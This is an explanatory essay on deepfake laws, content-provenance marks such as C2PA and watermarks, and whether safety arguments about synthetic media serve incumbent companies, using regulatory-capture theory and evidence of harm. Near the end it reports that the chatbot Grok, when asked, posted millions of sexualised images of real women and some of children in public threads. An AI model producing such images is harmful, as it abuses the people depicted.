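# When safety arguments about synthetic media serve incumbent interests, and how to tell

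## Deepfakes, the rules about them and the interests they affect

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. California's legal definition also requires that the content would falsely appear authentic and that the person did not consent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The committee's examples of harm include fake nude images of schoolgirls and a fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee joined a video call where every other participant was fake.

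Legislatures in the United States, Europe and China have passed laws on deepfakes and on marking AI-made content. Supporters defend these laws as protection against abuse, fraud and deception. Some also help incumbents, meaning established companies, industries or officeholders whose position a rule could protect against challengers. It is often unclear from a law's text which purpose a clause serves.

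The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image shared without consent, whether real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid complaint, along with any identical copies they know of. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to enforce this duty in May 2026. The FTC (2026) warned that platforms that fail to comply may have to pay $53,088 per violation. The rule protects people depicted in such images. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Act's sponsor, credited the idea to Elliston Berry and her mother, who came to his office after Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to take down a deepfake of Berry, then 14. Platforms bear the cost of staffing and running a complaints process. People who post lawful material may also be harmed if a platform removes it because of a mistaken or dishonest complaint, which is why the Electronic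 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the Act.

California's AI Transparency Act instead applies when an AI system produces the image. The legislature amended it in September 2026, and the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public in California can use. Where technically feasible, these providers must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in each image, video or audio file their system creates or alters. The mark must be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". The Act names no technology, but a company that has invented its own mark must still make it fit a standard that others wrote.

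This rule protects everyone who might take a generated picture for a photograph, a very large group in which each person gains a little. The cost falls unevenly on developers. Before the amendment, the duty covered only systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Now a two-person start-up has the same duty as Google, which was marking its output years before the law required it. That does not make the rule a favor to Google, because a small company's image generator can deceive people too, and the Act lets a provider send users to someone else's checking tool instead of building one. But we can't judge the California rule the way we can judge the federal one, by picturing a single victim and asking whether the rule would have helped her.

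### How marks on content work

Provenance data is information attached to a file about its origin and later changes. The best-known format for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard, also called C2PA, relies on signed metadata. Metadata is descriptive information stored with a file, such as the time and place a phone records with a photograph. Signing the metadata makes any later change to it detectable.

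When a camera, editing program or image generator that supports the C2PA standard saves a file, it records the tool, the date, any edits and any use of AI. It then calculates a cryptographic hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A viewer's software can recalculate the hash, check the signature against a matching public key and look up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Whoever keeps that list therefore has some say over whose signatures count. If everything matches, the file has not changed since the signer signed it. This does not show that the picture is truthful, because a staged photograph can also have a valid record.

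The main weakness of signed metadata is that it can be separated from the file. OpenAI, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, writes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that people strip it out on purpose, and that it can also disappear when a file is uploaded, converted to another format, resized or screenshotted.

A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the content itself that marks its origin. A hidden watermark changes the pixels or sound in ways that software can detect but people do not notice. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, alters the pixels of an image or of each frame of a video. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, designed it to survive cropping, filters and common forms of compression. A watermark holds less information than a metadata record, and reading it takes the right detector. *Why AI-Generated Content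 Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), a paper from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, points out that the detector is usually a proprietary tool made for one company's system.

Sources disagree about how durable watermarks are. OpenAI, which now adds SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata, says watermarks survive screenshots better than metadata does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that ordinary screenshot tools and editing programs strip them fairly easily. Part of the disagreement probably comes from grouping crude watermarks with good ones, and OpenAI also has a product to promote. There is less disagreement about deliberate removal, since Lisinska and Castro also conclude that no current technique withstands advanced attacks. Watermarks can also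 be forged. The committee describes running a genuine photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the watermark, so any detector would flag the real photograph as fake.

Signed metadata and hidden watermarks are both latent disclosures, which software can read but people do not see. A manifest disclosure is a label that a viewer or listener can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. People don't need software to notice it, which is why the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a civic group, objected when the 2026 amendment dropped the requirement to offer users one. But anyone can crop such a label out of a picture. The amendment's author also worried that visible labels teach people to treat everything unlabelled as real. TechNet, a technology trade group, called mandatory visible labels unfeasible and welcomed the change.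 Marks can also burden people whom nobody meant to regulate. Disability Rights California warned the legislature that when people with conditions such as ALS speak through an AI voice, a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability.

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the AI system, which is hard to secure with open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. This lets outside researchers inspect the model, which they cannot do with one that a company keeps on its own servers, but it also lets users delete the step that adds the watermark. A law can require the original developer to include a watermark, but a person making sexual deepfakes on a home computer has good reason to switch it off.

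### Four kinds of rule

Rules about synthetic media differ most usefully in whom they require to act, and at what point in the life of a file.

*Marking duties on AI developers* apply when a system creates the content. California's Act is one example. The laws listed in Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026) include two larger ones. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks and sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Chinese measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels.

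*Display duties on platforms and camera makers* deal with what happens to provenance data afterwards. A mark has no effect if no one reads it, so California also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data in what they view. Camera makers must let users attach such data to genuine recordings. The state committee saw a practical advantage in regulating cameras because only a limited number of companies make them, whereas almost anyone can generate images with open models.

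*Removal duties and liability* apply once content is public. The usual mechanism is notice and takedown, in which a platform must remove material after someone complains. Platforms that follow the specified steps usually get legal protection from liability, called a safe harbour. US copyright law has long worked this way, and it also lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice to contest the removal and ask for it back. The law firm Manatt reports in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* that the sponsors of that bill, a federal proposal on copies of people's voices and faces, added a similar procedure in 2026 after open internet groups criticised earlier drafts. Under a stricter version, notice and staydown, the platform must also use matching software to block later uploads of the removed item. If a platform risks a large penalty by leaving an item up and loses almost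 nothing by taking it down, a cautious company will take down a good deal of lawful material.

*Bans on particular uses* prohibit certain conduct but not the technology itself. Minnesota has two such bans. One makes it an offence to spread a deepfake meant to influence an election, within 90 days before the vote, without the consent of the person depicted (statute quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). The other, from 2026, bans AI "nudification", the making of realistic nude images from photographs of clothed people.

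The division between bans and marking duties is not perfect. Since August 2026 the EU has required clear labels on deepfakes (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content*, 2026), and much of that duty falls on whoever uses an AI system to make one. New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. These rules resemble bans more than marking duties because they attach a condition to a particular use.

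### Five kinds of incumbent

Large AI developers, large platforms, entertainment and music companies, authentication vendors and sitting politicians all have a stake in the rules about deepfakes, and they often want opposite things.

*Large AI developers* have little to fear from a duty to watermark synthetic media, because they already do it. Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that also covers partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA, with Apple to follow. If the law favours widely adopted marks, a smaller rival may have to license or imitate what these companies use. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a company gains from a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more. Developers have more to fear from bans on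 particular uses. X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop Minnesota's nudification ban, which had passed by 197 votes to 1. A judge has twice refused to block the law while the case continues, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

*Large platforms* bear the cost of display and removal duties, and their trade groups usually fight them. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed California's display duties on the ground that the technology was immature. But a rule that platforms dislike can protect the largest of them from competition. CCIA's *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025) estimated that the bill's 2025 version would cost a hypothetical start-up $1.64 million in its first year, about 19% of an average early funding round, and concluded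 that it "favors incumbents". The estimate comes from an opponent of the bill and assumes that one upload in every 200 draws a complaint, a guess that accounts for nearly half the yearly running cost. Even if that guess is wrong, matching software costs less per user for a company with a billion users than for one with ten thousand.

Entertainment and music companies earn money from famous voices and faces, so they have a direct interest in controlling digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. A duty to remove replicas can suit record companies but hurt social networks. The NO FAKES bill would make platforms liable for hosting replicas they know to be unauthorised. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), its endorsers include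 Universal, Warner, Sony Music and Disney. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, opposes the bill in its current form. It objects that a platform that fails to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, compared with $25,000 for one that tried in good faith, and it expects platforms to over-remove as a result.

YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI endorse the same bill as RAINN, an organisation for victims of sexual violence. A platform that already has matching software may not mind being required to use it, but an endorsement alone does not show why a company supports the bill.

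*Authentication vendors* sell the tools for complying with the rules. Digimarc, for example, makes digital watermarks. In *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, its chief executive, McCormack (2023), urged US senators to support watermarking standards that everyone would follow. He added that watermarks should not use open-source technology, because bad actors could exploit it. Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 720 patents and pending applications, and describes technology that competitors cannot use without a licence, so his advice plainly served the company's interests. But McCormack also told the senators that metadata is easy to remove, whether or not it is signed, and C2PA and OpenAI acknowledge this even though they had an interest in defending metadata. His argument against open-source watermarks deserves more suspicion because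 it has no such support from people with the opposite interest.

*Sitting politicians* write the rules and are also frequent subjects of deepfakes. President Trump said of the Take It Down Act, in remarks to Congress that the EFF published, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the NO FAKES bill, criticised Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor, for citing a deepfake that mocked her as a reason to pass it. However, officeholders disagree about such rules. Mary Franson, a serving state legislator, is among those challenging Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Courts can also overturn the laws they pass. A federal judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates close to elections,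 after Elon Musk's X Corp. and others challenged it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

### The question

Because there are interests on every side, pointing out that someone profits from a rule does little to show whether the rule is justified. Record companies would gain from a strong right against voice clones even if voice clones were ruining people's lives, and platforms would complain about the cost of removal even if removal worked perfectly. It is more useful to ask when a rule is justified by the harm it names, and when its details are better explained by whom they favour. Those details include who must comply, which standard counts, who is exempt and how large the penalties are. They can be bad because of haste, poor drafting or regulatory capture, in which a special interest steers a rule away from the public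 interest and towards its own.

Answering the question means comparing a rule's burden with its reach. The burden is everything the rule imposes on someone, including expense, engineering work, legal risk, lost speech or exclusion from a market. The reach is the share of the harm that passes through the people or tools the rule covers. Until someone measures both, we can't tell whether California was right to drop its one-million-user threshold. If small commercial image generators produce much of the deceptive material in circulation, the old threshold left a gap that the legislature was right to close. If most of that material comes from open-weight models whose users remove the marks, the change burdens small companies that obey the law and does little to reduce the deception.

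## What it means for a safety argument to serve an incumbent

A critic who says that a safety rule serves an incumbent may mean that the incumbent gains from the rule (interest), that it changed the rule (influence), or that its change made the rule worse for the public (distortion). Regulatory capture requires all three, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A company selling watermarks might persuade a legislature to require marks that survive cropping. If durable marks help people recognise fakes, the public gains along with the company, and this is ordinary lobbying with a good result. A legislature in a hurry might also copy a clause from another state's law and accidentally shut out every watermark but one. That leaves the public worse off and one vendor richer, but no one captured the legislature. Better drafting would have prevented the mistake, but stricter lobbying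 rules would not.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture similarly. Its definition excludes both policy failures in which companies had no part and successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public. It includes lobbying that weakens a rule, whereas older writing dealt mostly with companies that wanted more regulation.

### Why an industry might want regulation

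The best-known account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated the state's power to compel as a resource that an industry can use. An industry might want cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help with fixing prices, or restrictions on substitute products, as when butter producers want to suppress margarine.

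Stigler used the US quotas on imported oil to explain why industries often prefer barriers to competition over cash subsidies. By his figures, the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every company that later entered the business, whereas a barrier keeps the gain among existing companies. Similarly, a law that makes every image generator meet a technical standard could be worth more to an established developer than a grant if newcomers find the standard hard to meet.

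Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in politics than their sales give them in a market, so the largest company does not always win. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small businesses, like the user threshold that California has dropped, may therefore partly reflect their political influence as well as concern about unfair burdens.

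Stigler also tested the theory on truck weights. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. The limits had a public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but they also protected railroads from a new competitor. He compared the limits in 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a railroad haul and the share of state roads with a good surface. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to want strict limits. Consistent with this, limits for four-wheel trucks were about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average haul. Limits also tended to be higher in states with more farm trucks or better roads. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

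This is a correlation at one point in time, and states with long railroad hauls may have differed in other ways. Stigler conceded that good roads could be a result of trucking as well as a reason to allow it. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The results fit a mixture of private and public motives better than his general claim about regulation. A retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, calls that claim an overclaim.

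Texas and Louisiana offer stronger evidence than the averages. Both states limited a truck's payload to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so competition with the railroads can explain the difference in a way that road protection cannot.

Stigler's account mostly leaves out people who support a rule because they believe in it. Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, gave them a larger part in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed federal rules for another agency in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid economists would get rid of them. He compared this with US laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds,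 and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers were shut. A politician who voted for such a law could cite the Baptists' reasons in public, and the bootleggers' support did not make those reasons weaker.

Yandle's oldest example concerns a technical standard. The weavers of London obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as theirs. Buyers presumably found uniform cloth convenient, but weavers outside London had to change the dimensions of theirs.

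In the debate about deepfakes, victims' groups such as RAINN play roughly the role of the Baptists. The analogy is imperfect because a company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. A record label may have singers who are harmed by unlicensed voice clones and also want to sell licensed ones. Yandle also gave an explanation for clumsy rules that doesn't involve industry. Officials prefer simple, uniform requirements because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. That preference alone could produce a marking requirement that applies equally to Google and a two-person start-up.

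### How a company can profit from a rule it pays for

An incumbent can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, because its profit depends partly on how those costs compare. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss to drive others out. The predatory company loses money immediately and may never recover it. They noted that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

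A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one. Suppose a marking law costs every maker of an image generator $200,000 a year for engineers, lawyers and record-keeping, however many images the generator produces. If images sell for 5 cents each, a company that sells one million a year takes in $50,000 and cannot survive the law. A company that sells 100 million takes in $5 million and spends 4% of it on compliance.

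The larger company is $200,000 poorer unless something else changes. It gains if the closure of smaller competitors lets it raise its price by more than 0.2 cents an image without losing sales. At 5.5 cents, it would take in another $500,000 and end up $300,000 better off. It could also gain by winning its former competitors' customers. If it earns 2 cents on each additional image, it must sell 10 million more a year to break even, which is as many as ten of the smaller companies produce. If those customers turn to free open-weight models instead, the larger company gets neither the higher price nor the extra sales, so the law only costs it money.

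The example also assumes that both companies pay the same amount. If a free tool let the smaller one comply for $2,000 a year, its cost per image would equal the larger company's and the advantage of size would disappear. California's Act partly addresses this by letting providers use someone else's checking tool.

Salop and Scheffman worked out a condition for costs that grow with output, such as a licence fee on every watermarked image. They assumed one dominant company and a group of small competitors. The dominant company gains if

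A / M < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × e))

Here A is the rise in the dominant company's average cost per image, M is the rise in the small competitors' cost of making one more image, and s is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities d and e mean that if the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by d% and the small competitors expand their output by e%.

With a market share of one half and both elasticities equal to 1, the right-hand side is one third. A rule that costs small competitors 0.9 cents an image would then benefit the dominant company as long as its own cost rose by less than 0.3 cents. If buyers are more sensitive to price, so that d is 4, the limit falls to 0.1 cents. A larger market share also lowers the limit, so the most dominant companies don't always have the most to gain from this strategy. With both elasticities at 1 again, a company that makes 90% of the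 images gains only if its own cost rises by less than about 0.08 cents, because making the remaining 10% more expensive barely moves the market price.

A yearly bill that does not vary with output does not change the cost of making one more image, so it helps the larger company only if it makes competitors close or keeps new ones from starting. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the early theory concentrated on variable costs, and identifies a range of fixed costs for which the strategy is profitable. A range makes sense because a small bill drives nobody out and a very large one costs the larger company more than it gains. The distinction between fixed and variable costs matters for marking laws because legal advice and engineering are mostly fixed costs, while a patent licence fee may be charged per image.

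Regulation often falls harder on small firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), cites the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can. He also blames the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, for the exit of many smaller banks. But small US banks had been disappearing since the 1980s, so it is impossible to tell from the exits after 2010 alone how many the Act caused.

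Measuring the burden more carefully would not settle the question of motive. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states. They called this "predation by regulation". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, treat that conclusion as a large inference from a statistical correlation. An unequal burden shows that some companies had an interest in a rule, but not that they shaped it. A rule can cost small firms more simply because compliance has fixed costs.

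### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to learning, in a murder case, that neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

Carpenter and Moss discuss the example of cotton dust in American workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large companies in the industry had stopped asking for changes to the federal dust standard once they complied with it. He inferred that they now valued the standard because the cost of the equipment kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have survived because of inertia, public support, or the many points at which American institutions can block a change.

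They are just as sceptical of a famous letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view, and scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that it did. But the letter shows only what one interested person predicted. The same caution applies to a memo in which a company boasts of having shaped a law on synthetic media.

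Carpenter and Moss therefore argue that anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in the case at hand, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's own action caused the shift.

For a marking law, the first step is to state the law's goal, such as fewer people mistaking generated pictures for photographs. The second is to compare the clause that passed with an earlier draft or a workable alternative. The third requires some evidence of what the company did, such as wording it proposed that later appeared in the text. Lobbying filings can help with this, though they leave out a good deal.

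It is hard to decide what regulation in the public interest should aim for. When Wei and colleagues asked experts on AI policy, they collected 14 different goals. Most of the experts named preventing harm, but only a minority mentioned innovation, transparency or privacy. Someone who cares most about privacy could consider a law that requires marking synthetic media distorted, while someone else considers it a success, even if they agree on every fact about who lobbied for it.

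Some real capture will also go unproved under this standard, because companies do not usually publish their private conversations with legislators. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, describes capture as a matter of degree and kind. This makes the problem a little easier, because an accuser may be able to show that an industry distorted a single definition or exemption in an otherwise sound law.

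### How AI companies influence policy

Research on influence over AI policy has mostly looked at general-purpose AI, not synthetic media in particular. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, participants identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers think about. Participants identified direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, in 13 interviews, funding of academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. Officials' deference to technology executives and companies' influence on the media came up in seven interviews each.

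One interviewee, a researcher on AI ethics, thought that the heavy attention to text and image generation lets military, police and surveillance uses of AI go ignored. On that view, a company could benefit from this agenda-setting even if it lost the public argument about deepfakes.

The interviewees worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to care about protecting a market, but that is no longer true of the largest developers. The other said barriers to entry mean little when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is reasonable for the biggest models, but a start-up can build an image generator on an open-weight model for much less. A former congressional staffer described a motive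 that fits marking laws better. Large companies may want a law that requires what they already do, because it saves them new spending and forces competitors to match them.

The counts show the number of interviews in which a channel was treated as important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected the answers. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though they were concerned about the amount of industry influence.

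Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, influence over markets, avoidance of the law, influence over public debate and knowledge, and conflicting roles, such as an official who owns shares in a regulated company. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles. The most common justification for opposing regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

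The results depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had shared with each other because the articles concerned capture, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people coded each article separately, and the mechanisms they chose matched exactly for 21 articles, partly for 44 and not at all for 35. They then discussed the differences and settled on final labels. This much initial disagreement suggests that careful readers can differ over what counts as a mechanism of capture.

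Birhane and colleagues' list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look than as proof of distortion. They do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and their list mixes different kinds of evidence. Lobbying is a form of influence, and a minister's shares in an AI company are an interest, but neither is a distortion until someone shows that a rule became worse.

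Companies can also influence policy through their safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines technical measures that companies present as protecting the public and that may also help them avoid or shape regulation. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google urged it to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, which include methods that train a model on users' own devices without collecting their data in one place. Google then argued that such methods would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets, as the draft required. In another of the paper's examples, Anthropic responded to a proposed California safety law in 2024 by saying that testing AI models was too new a science for detailed legislation. Meanwhile, the leading developers were publishing voluntary frameworks built on the same kind of tests.

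Yew and Judge argue that these measures can work as described and still steer legislators away from binding rules. Voluntary watermarks could do both. A developer that marks its images can cite the marks as a reason no law is needed, and it can also say that the technology is too immature for a law to require. Trade groups made the immaturity argument against California's display duties. It may be correct, and it would also save their members money.

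An incumbent can therefore benefit from a strict rule, a weak one or no rule at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a different lesson from the theory of capture. He argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench established companies, because those companies are better organised than the public, which is left worse off. He would rely on general law, under which "fraud is still fraud" whether or not the fraudster uses a deepfake. But a well-organised industry can also use its organisation to keep existing law as it is, the outcome that most worried the people Wei and colleagues interviewed.

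### Whether industry support makes a rule protectionist

The argument that a rule must be protectionist because incumbents support it is common and sounds persuasive. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Established companies support the rule.
2. Companies support a rule only when they expect to profit from it.
3. They expect to profit from this rule because it burdens their competitors.
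4. A rule that profits established companies by burdening competitors exists to protect those companies and not the public.

The first premise depends on which companies someone chooses to count. Universal and Disney support the NO FAKES bill, while NetChoice opposes it. If support from some incumbents proved that the bill was protectionist, opposition from others should prove that it was not.

The second premise is fair as a rough generalisation about companies, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned other reasons for supporting regulation. One thought that some companies could sincerely accept public safety as a priority, and another that companies want stable rules. A company might count that stability as a kind of profit, but small competitors would share it.

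The third premise needs evidence in each case, because a company can profit from a safety rule without hurting any competitor. A bank that has to repay customers after a deepfake fraud has a financial reason to want less fraud. So does a video service that loses advertisers when fake videos of celebrities promote scams. In both cases the company and the public share an interest in acting, but their interests may differ on the details. The bank, for example, would probably prefer that somebody else paid for the fraud checks.

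Drug regulation is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise. Peltzman argued that approval rules favour large companies even when they improve health. The rules became stricter after the thalidomide disaster of the 1960s, in which a poorly tested drug caused birth defects and deaths among thousands of babies. The stricter rules gave large drug companies an advantage over small ones while also protecting patients from untested drugs. Whether the protection was worth the loss of competition depends on the size of each, which cannot be determined from who supported the rules.

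Rejecting an argument because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. If a watermark vendor says that metadata is easy to remove, anyone can test this by taking a screenshot, and the result doesn't depend on who made the claim. The vendor's interest is a reason to run the test, but not to assume without testing that metadata is secure.

A supporter's interest still matters, because people often have to take a company's word for something, such as what compliance would cost or how often its detector makes mistakes on files that no outsider has seen. In these cases, a source with money at stake deserves less trust than one without. So it makes sense to discount a vendor's unpublished error rate and still take seriously an argument from the same vendor that others can check. The same discount applies to an opponent's figures.

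Accusations of capture come from interested parties too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors are sincere when they make accusations that seem to suit their own interests. One example they give is the evidence that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave to the UK's House of Lords. In 2023, the firm announced that it would donate to political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. Its warnings about capture may still be right, but they need the same checking as a safety argument from Google.

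An accusation of capture can also change policy. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where the claim that ride-for-hire regulation had been captured helped make deregulation look legitimate. Carpenter and Moss observe that people who allege capture often want to abolish a rule when they could repair it. For example, if a watermarking law favoured the vendor that owned the necessary patents, a legislature could keep the law but require the vendor to license them cheaply.

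## What harms synthetic media do and how strong the evidence is

The strength of a charge of capture depends partly on how serious the harm behind a rule is, and the evidence of harm from synthetic media is uneven. Several independent measurements show that sexual deepfakes have hurt large numbers of people. Recorded fraud losses are also large, but only a small part of them involves AI. The evidence on elections, real recordings dismissed as fakes, and performers' lost income consists mostly of individual cases, experiments and plausible reasoning.

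### Sexual images made without consent

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted through the polling company YouGov. Eight per cent said that since turning 18 they had discovered a nude or sexual image of themselves made by digitally altering their face or body without their permission. Men reported this more often than women (9.4% against 6.6%).

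The question covered any digital alteration, so a face pasted onto another body by hand would count. An earlier survey that asked specifically about deepfakes found that 1.2% of respondents knew of one. The 8% figure therefore probably overstates how common AI-made images of this kind were in 2023. Both figures are also out of date, because image generators have become much better and easier to use. Both also omit people who never learned that such an image existed.

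Umbach and colleagues also asked victims how the abuse had affected them. For these questions, they grouped altered images with secret filming, theft of images, threats and the sharing of real images. About 61% of victims reported at least one harm, and a third said their mental health had suffered. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, so the harm can be unequal even where victimisation rates are similar. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, and 31% of victims had told nobody, so they won't appear in complaints to platforms or the police.

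UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that an estimated 1.2 million children or more across 11 countries were victims of sexual deepfakes in one year. In some of those countries, 1 child in 25 was affected. The estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or caregiver. It leaves out younger children and anyone who did not know about the images, and some teenagers may not want to disclose sexual abuse in an interview at home. UNICEF campaigns for stricter laws, but a household survey is a sound way to estimate how many people a harm affects.

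According to a court complaint cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, people visited nudification sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. That indicates heavy demand, but web traffic is an imprecise measure of harm because one user can account for many visits and a visit does not always produce an image.

### The Grok episode

To make and spread a sexual deepfake, an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, combined these steps. On the social network X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph by asking Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

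Requests to Grok for images surged after Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, probably showed sexualised women.

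The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

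CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not look at users' requests (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. Later accounts omit some of this detail. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and some pictures of children in swimwear may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.

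Other early counts were much lower. According to Indicator, one researcher found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at about 190 a minute. These counts don't contradict each other, because they use different days, samples and definitions, but people can choose whichever one makes the problem look more or less alarming.

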